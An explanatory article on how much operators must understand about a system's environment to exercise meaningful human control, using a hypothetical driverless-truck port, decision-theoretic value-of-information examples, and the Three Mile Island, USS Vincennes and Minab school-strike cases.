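# Situation awareness and human control: how well operators must understand a system's environment to oversee it

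## What must an operator understand about the situation, and why does control depend on it?

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around them, what it means, and what will probably happen next. Researchers first studied it in pilots and now study it wherever people work with complex machines. It matters for human control because people increasingly control machines by supervising them. The machine does the work, while a person called the operator watches and can approve, stop or correct what it does. These powers are of little use unless the operator understands the situation well enough to know when to intervene.

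In a hypothetical case, an operator in a control room at a container port supervises a driverless truck. Her screen shows a map of the yard with the truck's position, speed and planned route, and the stop button next to it works. The truck turns into a lane between two stacks of containers, where a mechanic is kneeling to repair a refrigeration unit. The operator has about ten seconds to press the button, but she doesn't know she needs to, because the map doesn't show people and she has no camera on the lane.

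The operator's screen looks the same whether or not a mechanic is in the lane, so she will act the same either way. An informed choice is one that would have changed if the relevant facts had been different, because the person choosing knew them. Her choice to let the truck continue is therefore not informed, but an auditor who checked only for a working stop button would still report that a human was in control.

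### The NATO team's six dimensions

A NATO exploratory team on "meaningful human control over AI-based systems" tried to specify what such an auditor should check. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, presented the proposal in 2019. The working description from the NATO research is that humans have control when they can make timely, informed choices to influence an AI-based system in order to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, now or later. The team also named six dimensions of control. The table applies each dimension to the port, as restated in Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*.

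| Dimension | What it measures | The port operator |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action the person can choose from | She may stop the truck or let it go on |
| Ability to affect the system | How far the controls allow the person to change the system's behaviour, in real time or through limits set in advance | The button works |
| Time | Whether the person has long enough to take in information, decide and act | About ten seconds |
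| Situation understanding | Whether the person understands the situation accurately enough to make an informed choice | She does not know about the mechanic |
| System understanding | Whether the person knows the system's state well enough to judge where its information comes from, how good it is, and why the system decides as it does | She knows the truck's route, speed and sensor status |
| Prediction | How well the person can foresee the system's behaviour in different circumstances, and the effects of the environment | She can foresee the truck's path but not the collision |

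Each dimension is a matter of degree. The situation dimension ranges from having no information about the situation to having a completely accurate representation of the world in which the system acts, on which to base an informed choice. Real operators fall somewhere in between, and their understanding changes as the situation changes or a data link drops out.

The port operator is far from the bottom of the scale. Her map may place several thousand containers correctly but leave out one man. It would then be very accurate by any count of items but useless for the decision she has to make. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal this problem. The dimension accounts for it by requiring understanding good enough "to make an informed choice", which ties the standard to a particular decision.

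High scores elsewhere in the table do not make up for the missing knowledge. Another minute would help the operator only if she spent it finding out more, for instance by radioing the yard. A better brake would stop the truck sooner once she decided to stop it, but she has no grounds for that decision. Stopping the truck whenever it enters a lane she cannot see would protect the mechanic, but it would also stop the truck when the lane is empty. Boardman and Butcher separated two motives for wanting human control. "Meaningful" control keeps a system within ethical and legal obligations, and "effective" control makes it perform well. An operator without situation awareness can usually get one of these only by giving up some of the other.

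Boardman and McNeish also discuss "nominal human control", a term that diplomats have taken up in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It describes a person whom an organisation has put into a system mainly to satisfy a policy, or to serve as a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for an accident as the front of a car absorbs the impact. Such a person lacks the time, understanding or ability to change what happens, so their control is an illusion. The port operator fits the description, although her employer may have acted in good faith.

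### Knowing the place and knowing the machine

An operator can have situation awareness without system understanding, or the reverse. The two are easy to confuse because an operator usually gets both from the same screen. The port operator understands the machine but does not know what is happening in the lane. Suppose a foreman is standing at the far end of the lane. He can see the truck and the mechanic, who is wearing ear defenders and has not noticed anything. But he does not know that the truck's obstacle sensor failed an hour ago, so he expects the truck to brake by itself and leaves the emergency switch alone.

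Predicting what the system will do is a separate ability. An engineer with a live camera and full diagnostics might know that the mechanic is there and the sensor is working, but not whether the truck's software will treat a man kneeling under a tarpaulin as an obstacle. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) uses the term "interaction awareness" for knowing how a system will react to what it meets. Kwik gives the example of an artillery officer who knows the mortar but cannot allow for the wind. Kwik also repeats a famous story, of doubtful origin, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones with apparently high accuracy, until someone found that it was sorting the pictures by whether the sky was overcast or sunny. A commander with that network could know the position of every tank and still badly misjudge what the weapon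 would do.

Much of the research literature uses "situation awareness" for all of this. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) includes a person's awareness of an AI system's status, its performance and the information it holds. Here the term covers only awareness of what is happening around the system, because gaps in the two kinds of awareness need different remedies. A display of the truck's confidence in its route does not show the operator who is in the lane. "Situational awareness" also has a separate meaning, which is an AI model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

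The two kinds of knowledge overlap somewhat. The truck's position, for example, is a fact about both the machine and the lane. A workable test is whether the operator would still need the fact if a human were driving the truck. She would need to know where the truck was and who was in front of it, but not the status of an obstacle sensor.

### Perception, comprehension, projection

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into three levels. Level 1 is perception, noticing what is present "within a volume of time and space". Level 2 is comprehension, understanding what those things mean. Level 3 is projection, anticipating what state they will be in a little later. Critics dispute how well the levels describe human thinking, but they have held up as a list of what an operator has to get right, and most of the field's measures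 and design methods build on them.

A camera on the lane would let the port operator reach each level in turn. At level 1, she notices an open toolbox on the ground and a bicycle leaning against a container. At level 2, she understands that somebody is working there, probably out of sight behind the refrigeration unit. At level 3, she expects the truck to reach the toolbox in ten seconds and the mechanic to stay where he is. She now has a reason to press the button while there is still time.

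She can go wrong at each step. She may be watching another truck and never see the toolbox. She may see it but take it for rubbish. Or she may correctly understand that a mechanic is there but wrongly expect the truck to turn off one lane earlier, and so let it run on. This last mistake is one of projection, the level at which situation awareness depends on the other kinds of knowledge, because what happens next depends partly on what the machine does.

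The definition describes what one person knows, but in most organisations knowledge is spread among many people. The port's maintenance office knew where the mechanic was because it had sent him to the lane and put his name on a work sheet, but that sheet is in a different building from the operator, who has the button. The National Academies describe this problem using Endsley's idea of team situation awareness, the degree to which every member of a team has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. By that standard, a team fails if one member has a fact and the member who needs it does not.

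### Two gaps

The operator sees the world only through a situational representation, which is the information that displays, databases, maps and reports give her. She forms her own picture from it. The truth about the mechanic can therefore be lost in two places before she decides, because the representation may not match the world and her picture may not match the representation.

The map without people is an example of the first gap, as are a camera image that froze thirty seconds ago and a database in which a clerk has typed the wrong lane number. An enemy or a vandal can also create this gap on purpose. The National Academies warn of attacks on the integrity of the data flowing into a system, which are harder to spot than an attack that shuts a sensor down. The gap also widens with time if nobody updates the representation. The toolbox that she overlooked, or took for rubbish, belongs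 to the second gap, because the camera was showing it correctly.

An operator may fail to stop a truck from hitting a mechanic because the system's map is wrong or because the operator doesn't understand a correct map. In either case, an investigator could accurately write that the operator "lacked situation awareness", but that finding doesn't identify what to fix. Sensors, surveys and faster updates can make the map more accurate, but they don't help the operator understand it. Layout, training and a lighter workload can improve the operator's understanding, but a clear display of a wrong map will only make the operator more confident in the error. The NATO scale does not separate these two problems. Its name refers to a person's understanding, while its upper extreme refers to an accurate representation, which an operator could have without understanding it.

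These gaps do not always accumulate, because an operator's picture can be more accurate than the representation she works from. An operator with years in the yard may know that mechanics check the refrigerated containers at six every evening, and keep trucks out of that lane although her map shows it empty. Organisations that judge operators' knowledge by what was on the screen will overestimate what some operators knew and underestimate what others knew.

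### How much must the person know?

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons. It is now a policy term for control in which people can make timely, informed choices that affect what a system does, although states have never agreed on a definition. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, derive it from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

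Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate the second premise with a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb goes on. A human fires the weapon, but would do so whenever the bulb lit, no matter what stood in front of the weapon. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that this person lacks control because they lack information, but there is disagreement about how much information would be enough.

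Article 36 asked in 2013 for "adequate" contextual information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group of experts, asked for much more: "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and a commander who could notice and respond to any change since the planning stage. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have used weapons without a perfect live view of the target since at least the catapult. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and nobody says that the pilot lacks control. They prefer the "adequate" standard, which they define as enough information about the target, the weapon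 and the context for a person to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful. Each person in the chain can also work without the whole picture. A pilot may rely on a target that others have checked, so long as this does not become blind trust.

This argument is convincing about what states will sign, but it proves less about control. Armies' long acceptance of the catapult shows that they tolerate some loss of control once the stone is in the air, not that they lose none. The NATO scale is compatible with both observations because it treats the complete picture as the end of a range and leaves open which point on the range is sufficient for a given use. "Enough to judge lawfulness" is a hard standard for operators to apply because they may not know what information they are missing. The port operator did not know about the mechanic, so she would have said that her information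 was adequate.

Roff and Moyes say that a user should understand three things: the outcomes sought, the technology, and the context of its use. The first has no counterpart among the six NATO dimensions. It covers outcomes to avoid as well as outcomes to achieve, and it matters because an operator who does not know what she is supposed to prevent can see the whole yard and still not know what to look for. They also insist that a predictable, reliable and transparent machine cannot secure control by itself, since the user cannot learn from those qualities what else is in the environment. They add that a person has to activate the technology while the contextual information is still relevant.

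Kwik compared statements by states, organisations and scholars from 2013 to 2021 and identified three kinds of awareness in them. Technical awareness concerns the system, contextual awareness concerns the environment, and interaction awareness concerns how the two will affect each other. Kwik uses them to explain why a supervisor with the power to intervene may have no real control. The supervisor may not understand the system, may trust it too much, or, like the port operator, may know too little about its surroundings to intervene correctly.

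Kwik, however, focuses on the "deployer", the commander who decides whether to use the weapon. In Kwik's sequence, the commander must gain awareness before choosing a weapon and setting limits on its use, and can still decline to deploy if that awareness is unobtainable. This focus on the deployer matters where live supervision is impossible. Boardman and McNeish list the usual reasons: an adversary jams the link, the system has to react too fast, or there are more machines or more information than people can follow. Control then has to come from limits set beforehand, so whoever sets them must already understand the situation and how it may change.

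Some of those limits act on the environment instead of on the machine. Kwik describes, among other measures, setting a perimeter around the area of operation and closing terrain or airspace to civilian traffic. Both keep the environment as the commander last knew it. At the port, the equivalent is a gate that locks people out of a lane before a truck may enter. The operator's map still has no symbol for people, but the operator doesn't need one as long as the gate keeps people out.

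## How does accurate information make a choice better, and when does it make no difference?

Information can improve a choice only if it could change that choice. If the port operator would stop the truck whatever her screen showed, a better screen would make no difference. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, uses this idea to measure the value of information, which is the average result of choosing with the information minus the average result of the best choice without it.

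Suppose a bystander is in the lane 10% of the time when a truck is about to enter. The operator can approve the truck or stop it. Approving earns the port 10 points if the lane is empty and loses it 200 points if someone is there, while stopping earns nothing. Without information, approving every truck would average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 points, so her best choice is to stop every truck and score 0. With perfect information, she would approve only the 90% of trucks with an empty lane ahead and average 9 points across all trucks. Perfect information is therefore worth 9 points per truck, and no real camera or survey can be worth more.

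Ronald Howard set out this method in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact for a fee. A company should spend no more on an experiment to learn that fact than it should pay the clairvoyant. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing its own costs, because the company can use the rival bid to decide whether to win the contract.

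Howard contrasted this with Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures the information in a message by how improbable the message was. In Shannon's sense, losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally informative if they are equally likely. By that measure, the port operator's map contains a lot of information, though it is worth nothing for her decision about the truck. Perfect information would also be worth nothing to her if the stop button were broken, since every truck would enter the lane whatever she knew.

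### How accurate is accurate enough?

Real displays make mistakes. Suppose the operator has a light that shows either "clear" or "person", and that it is right with probability q whether or not anyone is in the lane. If she follows it, she gains 10 points each time it correctly shows "clear" and loses 200 each time it wrongly does so. Her average is

0.9 × q × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 200 = 29q − 20.

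That comes to 3.2 points when q is 0.8, 6.1 when it is 0.9 and 7.55 when it is 0.95. It falls to zero when q is about 0.69, and below that she would do better to ignore the light and stop every truck.

She should ignore a light that is right 60% of the time, even though it contains some information, because approving a truck is the better choice only if the chance of a bystander is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. When the 60% light shows "clear", the chance falls from 10% to 6.9%, which is still too high. An 80% light would lower it to 2.7%. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives general conditions under which a first small amount of information has no value, as in this case, and others under which even a small amount is useful.

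The threshold changes with the loss from entering an occupied lane, which is the only input that varies in the table. A loss of 20 might stand for a crushed pallet.

| Loss if the lane is occupied | Best policy without information | Value of perfect information | Accuracy above which the light helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Approve every truck (average 7) | 2 | 0.82 |
| 90 | Approving and stopping are equally good (0) | 9 | 0.50 |
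| 200 | Stop every truck (0) | 9 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | Stop every truck (0) | 9 | 0.96 |

An 80% light is good enough when the loss is 200, but useless when the loss is 2,000 or only 20. At 20, the port does better letting every truck through than stopping for the light's false warnings. Even a poor light helps an operator who would otherwise be undecided.

A rule requiring "adequate" information therefore could not set one level of accuracy for all uses, or even for one machine at all hours. If people were in the lane 30% of the time during shift changes, an operator who followed the 80% light would average −6.4 points, even though the light was as accurate as before. She has to know how often people are in the lane to know whether she can rely on the light.

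A port that lets trucks move while there is any chance of a collision has already accepted some risk of injury in exchange for deliveries, whether or not anyone has written down the numbers. Many people will still object to weighing an injury against deliveries on a single scale, and the law may forbid some of these trades.

### Misses and false alarms

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish a miss, when the light shows "clear" but someone is there, from a false alarm, when it shows "person" but the lane is empty. If m is the share of bystanders that the light misses and f is the share of empty lanes that set off a false alarm, following the light is worth 9 − 20m − 9f points.

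A jumpy light misses 2% of bystanders and gives a false alarm in 18% of empty lanes, while a quiet light misses 18% of bystanders and gives a false alarm in 2% of empty lanes. Because most lanes are empty, the quiet light is right 96% of the time and the jumpy light only 84%. Yet the jumpy light is worth more, at 6.98 points per truck compared with 5.22. If only the pallet were in danger, the quiet light would be better.

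The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. One source is "more informative" than another if somebody could imitate the weaker source by adding random noise to the stronger one, without looking at the world again. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) restates his theorem that this condition holds exactly when the stronger source does at least as well in every decision problem. A 90% light is more informative than an 80% light, since reversing one in eight of its readings at random would produce the 80% light. Adding noise can't turn the jumpy light into the quiet one, or the quiet one into the jumpy one, so the choice between them depends on what the operator has to decide. When there are only two possible states of the world, as in the lane, *Equivalent Comparisons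 of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that each source's two error rates are enough to make the comparison.

Some experimental evidence supports using sensitive alarms where misses have serious consequences. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, a system that gave four false alarms for each miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. But the formula for the light doesn't account for people starting to ignore alarms that are often false. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), on a system that listens for hidden hazards and warns drivers, reports that a false-positive rate of 1% per time window produced 58 false alarms per hour. That estimate is rough because it comes from about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, and so from about six alarms, but even a small error rate quickly produces many false alarms when a machine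 checks continuously.

### When a trusted display is worse than none

Suppose the light has stuck on "clear". An operator who believes it will approve every truck and average −11 points. Without the light she would have stopped every truck and scored 0, so the port would be better off removing the light. The stuck light is still right 90% of the time, because the lane is empty 90% of the time. A working light with q = 0.9 is worth 6.1 points but is right just as often, so an auditor who counted only correct readings could not tell the two lights apart.

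The stuck light does harm only because the operator trusts it. If she knows it is stuck, she can ignore it and still score 0. A light wired backwards, so that it was always wrong, would be worth 9 points to an operator who knew this and −20 to one who did not.

Most displays fail only some of the time. Suppose the 95% light freezes on "clear" for one truck in ten and the operator does not notice. Her average falls from 7.55 points per truck to about 5.7. If the screen also showed when the light last updated, she could stop the truck whenever the reading was old, and would average about 6.8. The time stamp would raise her average by about 1.1 points, even though it contains no information about the lane.

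Blackwell's theorem assumes that the person makes the best possible choice after each reading, so it does not rule out such losses. Iqbal and Rainforth studied decision-makers who follow a fixed rule instead. Suppose that, under the port's manual, the operator must approve a truck whenever the chance of a bystander is below 10%. With no display, the chance is exactly 10%, so she stops the truck. With the 60% light, each "clear" reading lowers the chance to 6.9%, so she must approve. She then averages −2.6, which means the extra information has made her decisions worse.

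Iqbal and Rainforth proved that, for rules like this one that depend only on the person's belief, more information never hurts on average if and only if the expected loss is a concave function of that belief. Concavity means that the expected loss at the person's present belief is at least as large as the average expected loss at the beliefs a new reading could lead to. The manual's rule fails this condition because the expected loss is zero at a belief of 10% but averages 2.6 after the light moves that belief up or down.

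People can make the same mistake without a manual. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) compares people who overreact to information, changing their beliefs more than the evidence justifies, with people who underreact. For anyone who overreacts, there are decisions in which information leaves them worse off than having none, with no limit on how much worse. People who underreact are never worse off on average than with no information, though they may do worse with a more informative source than with a less informative one. An operator who mistakes the 60% light for a 90% light will follow it and average −2.6. If she mistakes an 80% light for a 60% light, she will stop every truck. She then misses the 3.2 points she could have gained by using the light, but is no worse off than if she had no light.

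An operator can also overreact by counting the same evidence twice. If two 60% lights make their errors independently and both show "clear", the chance of a bystander is 4.7%, just low enough to approve the truck. If both lights get their signal from the same camera, the chance is still 6.9%, as with one light. Economists call overlooking this kind of overlap "correlation neglect". To avoid it, an analyst has to value each source by what it adds. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value of a signal as the improvement an ideal decision-maker would get from adding it to the information they already had.

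The positive values given here for the light assume that the operator uses it as well as possible. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that real results can be lower because people misinterpret a machine's recommendations or give them the wrong weight. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's ability to detect signals. But they also note recent studies in which people with an aid fell well short of the best performance it made possible.

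One reason accurate information can improve a choice is that people often do not know how reliable an aid is. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) describes Canadian defence experiments on an aid that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. Participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability. When the experimenters told them the true figure, they trusted the aid and relied on it appropriately, although the aid itself was no more accurate than before. The researchers judged reliance by comparing each person's readiness to shoot with the mathematically best level.

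### When looking costs more than it gains

Information that takes no time or effort to get cannot hurt someone who uses it properly, but looking at a display takes time. Horvitz and Barry (1995) accounted for this time in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, their work on displays for the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters. If an engine had a problem during a burn, the engineers had to decide quickly whether to continue, halt or redirect fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, but halting too early could force it to ditch in the ocean.

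The computer already had all the sensor data, so the problem was choosing which items to show the engineer. Horvitz and Barry's method works out what an expert would do with the items already on the screen and what the expert would do after seeing one more. It then uses all the data to compare the two actions. The extra item has no value if the action stays the same. If the action changes, the item's net value also depends on how much worse the outcome becomes while the engineer is reading.

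Suppose the port operator has the light, which is right 80% of the time, and can wait for a camera reading that is right 95% of the time. The camera reading is worth 4.35 points more than the light. If the truck waits at the lane entrance in the meantime, and each second of delay loses half a point, she should wait up to 8.7 seconds for the reading. If the camera takes longer, she should go by the light.

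If the truck keeps moving while she waits, a late decision has the same effect as approval. If d is the chance that she runs out of time, waiting for the camera is worth 7.55 × (1 − d) − 11 × d. This is better than following the light only if d is below about 23%. Above 41%, waiting is worse even than stopping every truck. If stopping does little harm and is easy to reverse, she can avoid this risk by stopping the truck before she checks the camera. The Shuttle engineers could not do this safely, because halting the burn was dangerous too.

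Looking also takes effort, and the person looking may get little of the benefit. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI system's answer or solve the problem alone. Because solving it takes effort, a rational person may accept the system's answer even when their own would be more likely to be right. If the port operator personally bore 1% of the port's gains and losses, a camera reading worth 4.35 points to the port would be worth about 0.04 to her, and she might reasonably not look. The paper proposes a bonus for people who make the decision themselves. A bonus for checking the camera could make checking worthwhile for her, but the port would also pay her for checks that could not change her decision.

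## How do operators come to act on a wrong picture?

In three disasters, trained people trusted false information, as the port operator did with the stuck light. Each time, evidence against it was within reach. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators misunderstood what a light on the control panel meant. On the cruiser USS Vincennes, the crew misread instruments that were correct. Before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, planners relied on a record that had been accurate until the site changed.

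### Three Mile Island: a light that followed the command

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed. The reactor shut down automatically and the pressure fell. About thirteen seconds into the accident, the control system cut the electric power that held the valve open, which should have closed it. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

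A light on the control panel had come on when the valve opened. It now went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light was on the circuit that powered the valve, so it went out when the power went off, whether or not the valve had closed. The plant had added the light only a year earlier, after an incident in which the control room had no indication of the valve's position.

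A valve nearly always closes when commanded to, so the light would have passed almost any test of its accuracy. But it was wrong when the valve failed to close, which was when the operators needed it.

The operators had other evidence that the valve was open. Steam from the valve ran down a drain pipe, and under the plant's procedures a pipe temperature above 200°F was a sign of an open valve. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but the crew dismissed the reading because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and the pipe usually ran hot. Gauges for the tank at the end of the pipe would also have shown the leak, but they were on the back of a tall instrument panel, out of sight from the main console. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind.

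Because they thought the valve was closed, the operators then misread an instrument that was working. No gauge showed how much water covered the reactor core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. With the valve open, water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. Its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion a surge in pressure could break the pipes. Emergency pumps had started automatically after about two minutes and were forcing in the water that the reactor needed, but the operators concluded that there was too much water and cut the flow.

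About half the core melted in the accident at Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Their controls worked, but the plant would have been safer that morning if they had been unable to intervene.

The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the pressurizer level rise and cut the emergency water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was undamaged because it was running at low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote memos warning that the same response at full power could uncover the core, but no clear instruction reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The leak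 there continued until somebody closed a second valve in the same line. By one operator's account, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it.

### USS Vincennes: a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with airlines. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai and 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

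The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show the plane climbing steadily, reaching about 12,000 feet by the time the captain fired, and transmitting a civilian identification code. But in the combat information center, where the crew operates the ship's sensors and weapons, people were reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, as an attacker would.

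Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, reconstructed how the crew came to believe that the airliner was an F-14. They knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. A sailor queried the new contact electronically and received a military code that the crew associated with those fighters. By Fogarty's account, the sailor had set the equipment to listen at the range of the airfield and didn't adjust it as the airliner flew on, so the reply probably came from a military plane on the ground. Someone checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. By then people were calling the contact an F-14 over the ship's internal circuits, and later reports were consistent with that identification. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial plane, and the captain acknowledged him.

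Fogarty called what followed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that crew members unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they already expected. The display made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude. Operators could call it up as a number on a small readout, but to tell whether a plane was climbing, they had to remember the previous number and compare the two during a gun battle, while the ship was turning hard.

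In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway pointed to another possible cause. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the computers merged the tracks under one of them. The other number was then assigned to a distant American attack plane, which was descending. Anyone on the Vincennes who typed in the airliner's old number would have seen the attack plane's falling altitude. If that happened, the way the system labelled its tracks was partly at fault, and misreading explains less than Fogarty's account suggests. The two explanations are compatible, but neither accounts for the crew members who had the right track in front of them and still reported a descent.

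Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between hearing that the plane might be a threat and deciding to fire. He relied mostly on what other people told him. The supposed descent was only one of his reasons. The plane had also come from a military airfield, was flying towards the ship and had not answered radio warnings. Those three things were true, but they would also be true of an airliner on that route whose pilots did not realise that the warnings were for them. It is hard to say whether the correct altitude alone would have stopped him. David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, tracked the same plane and judged that it was no threat.

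The reports that reached Rogers were also less independent than they sounded. Several people were telling him about a hostile fighter, but much of their confidence came from the same military code, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Minab: a record that nobody corrected

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, gives a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post article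 reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites an Iranian state media figure of 168 and notes that there is no final count.

The school building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. A New York Times analysis of satellite images, reported in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), found that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times.

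At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the remarks never reached a commander. Others reviewed the building several times in the following years, but they didn't update the database either.

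The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical entries among several thousand outdated targets there, according to the Los Angeles Times report. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, said the database had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement is years late, and in April 2026, two months after the strike, a revised Pentagon targeting document still named MIDB as the authoritative source for lists of targets and of places that forces must not strike. According to the Oman Observer, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data on the school, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and Iran's navy had not been a high priority.

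The New York Times found that targeting officials were also working from imagery that had not been updated in seven years. The age of the imagery does not explain the whole error, because an image from 2019 would have been taken after the new walls and entrances were finished, and commercial images from 2018 already show a soccer pitch and play markings. The old imagery would probably have been good enough for someone looking for signs of a school, but reviewers who believed the database entry had no particular reason to look for them. The mistake began with an outdated record, but it seems to have persisted because reviewers did not understand what was visible.

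### Why the reviews did not catch it

Military doctrine divides the work on a target before a strike among intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. Yet confidence that the school was a military site stayed high from stage to stage, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings.

Additional reviewers help only if they bring information from a different source, such as a new photograph or an internet search. If five reviewers worked independently and each caught half of all wrongly classified sites, only 1 error in 32 would get past all five. But if all five checked the site against the same database entry, they would all find that it matched, and together they would catch no more errors than one reviewer would. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, argues that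 an image and an agency's label are only a starting point and that targeting staff should confirm them with other intelligence, as close to real time as possible. He also says that reliance on outdated imagery was common.

The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and assess who is likely to be there. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of them, and the team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. A review was not mandatory, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the error.

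Under American doctrine, commanders can also choose to use a "target vetting" process, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

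Planners also had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 candidate targets after negotiations with Iran collapsed, according to The New Indian Express, although they had picked the targets beforehand. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked. The pace explains why nobody corrected the entry in February 2026, but not why it went uncorrected for the seven years before that.

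In 1999, a similar mistake happened without any such rush. Using outdated maps, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and an airstrike on it killed three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site, as the Oman Observer recounts.

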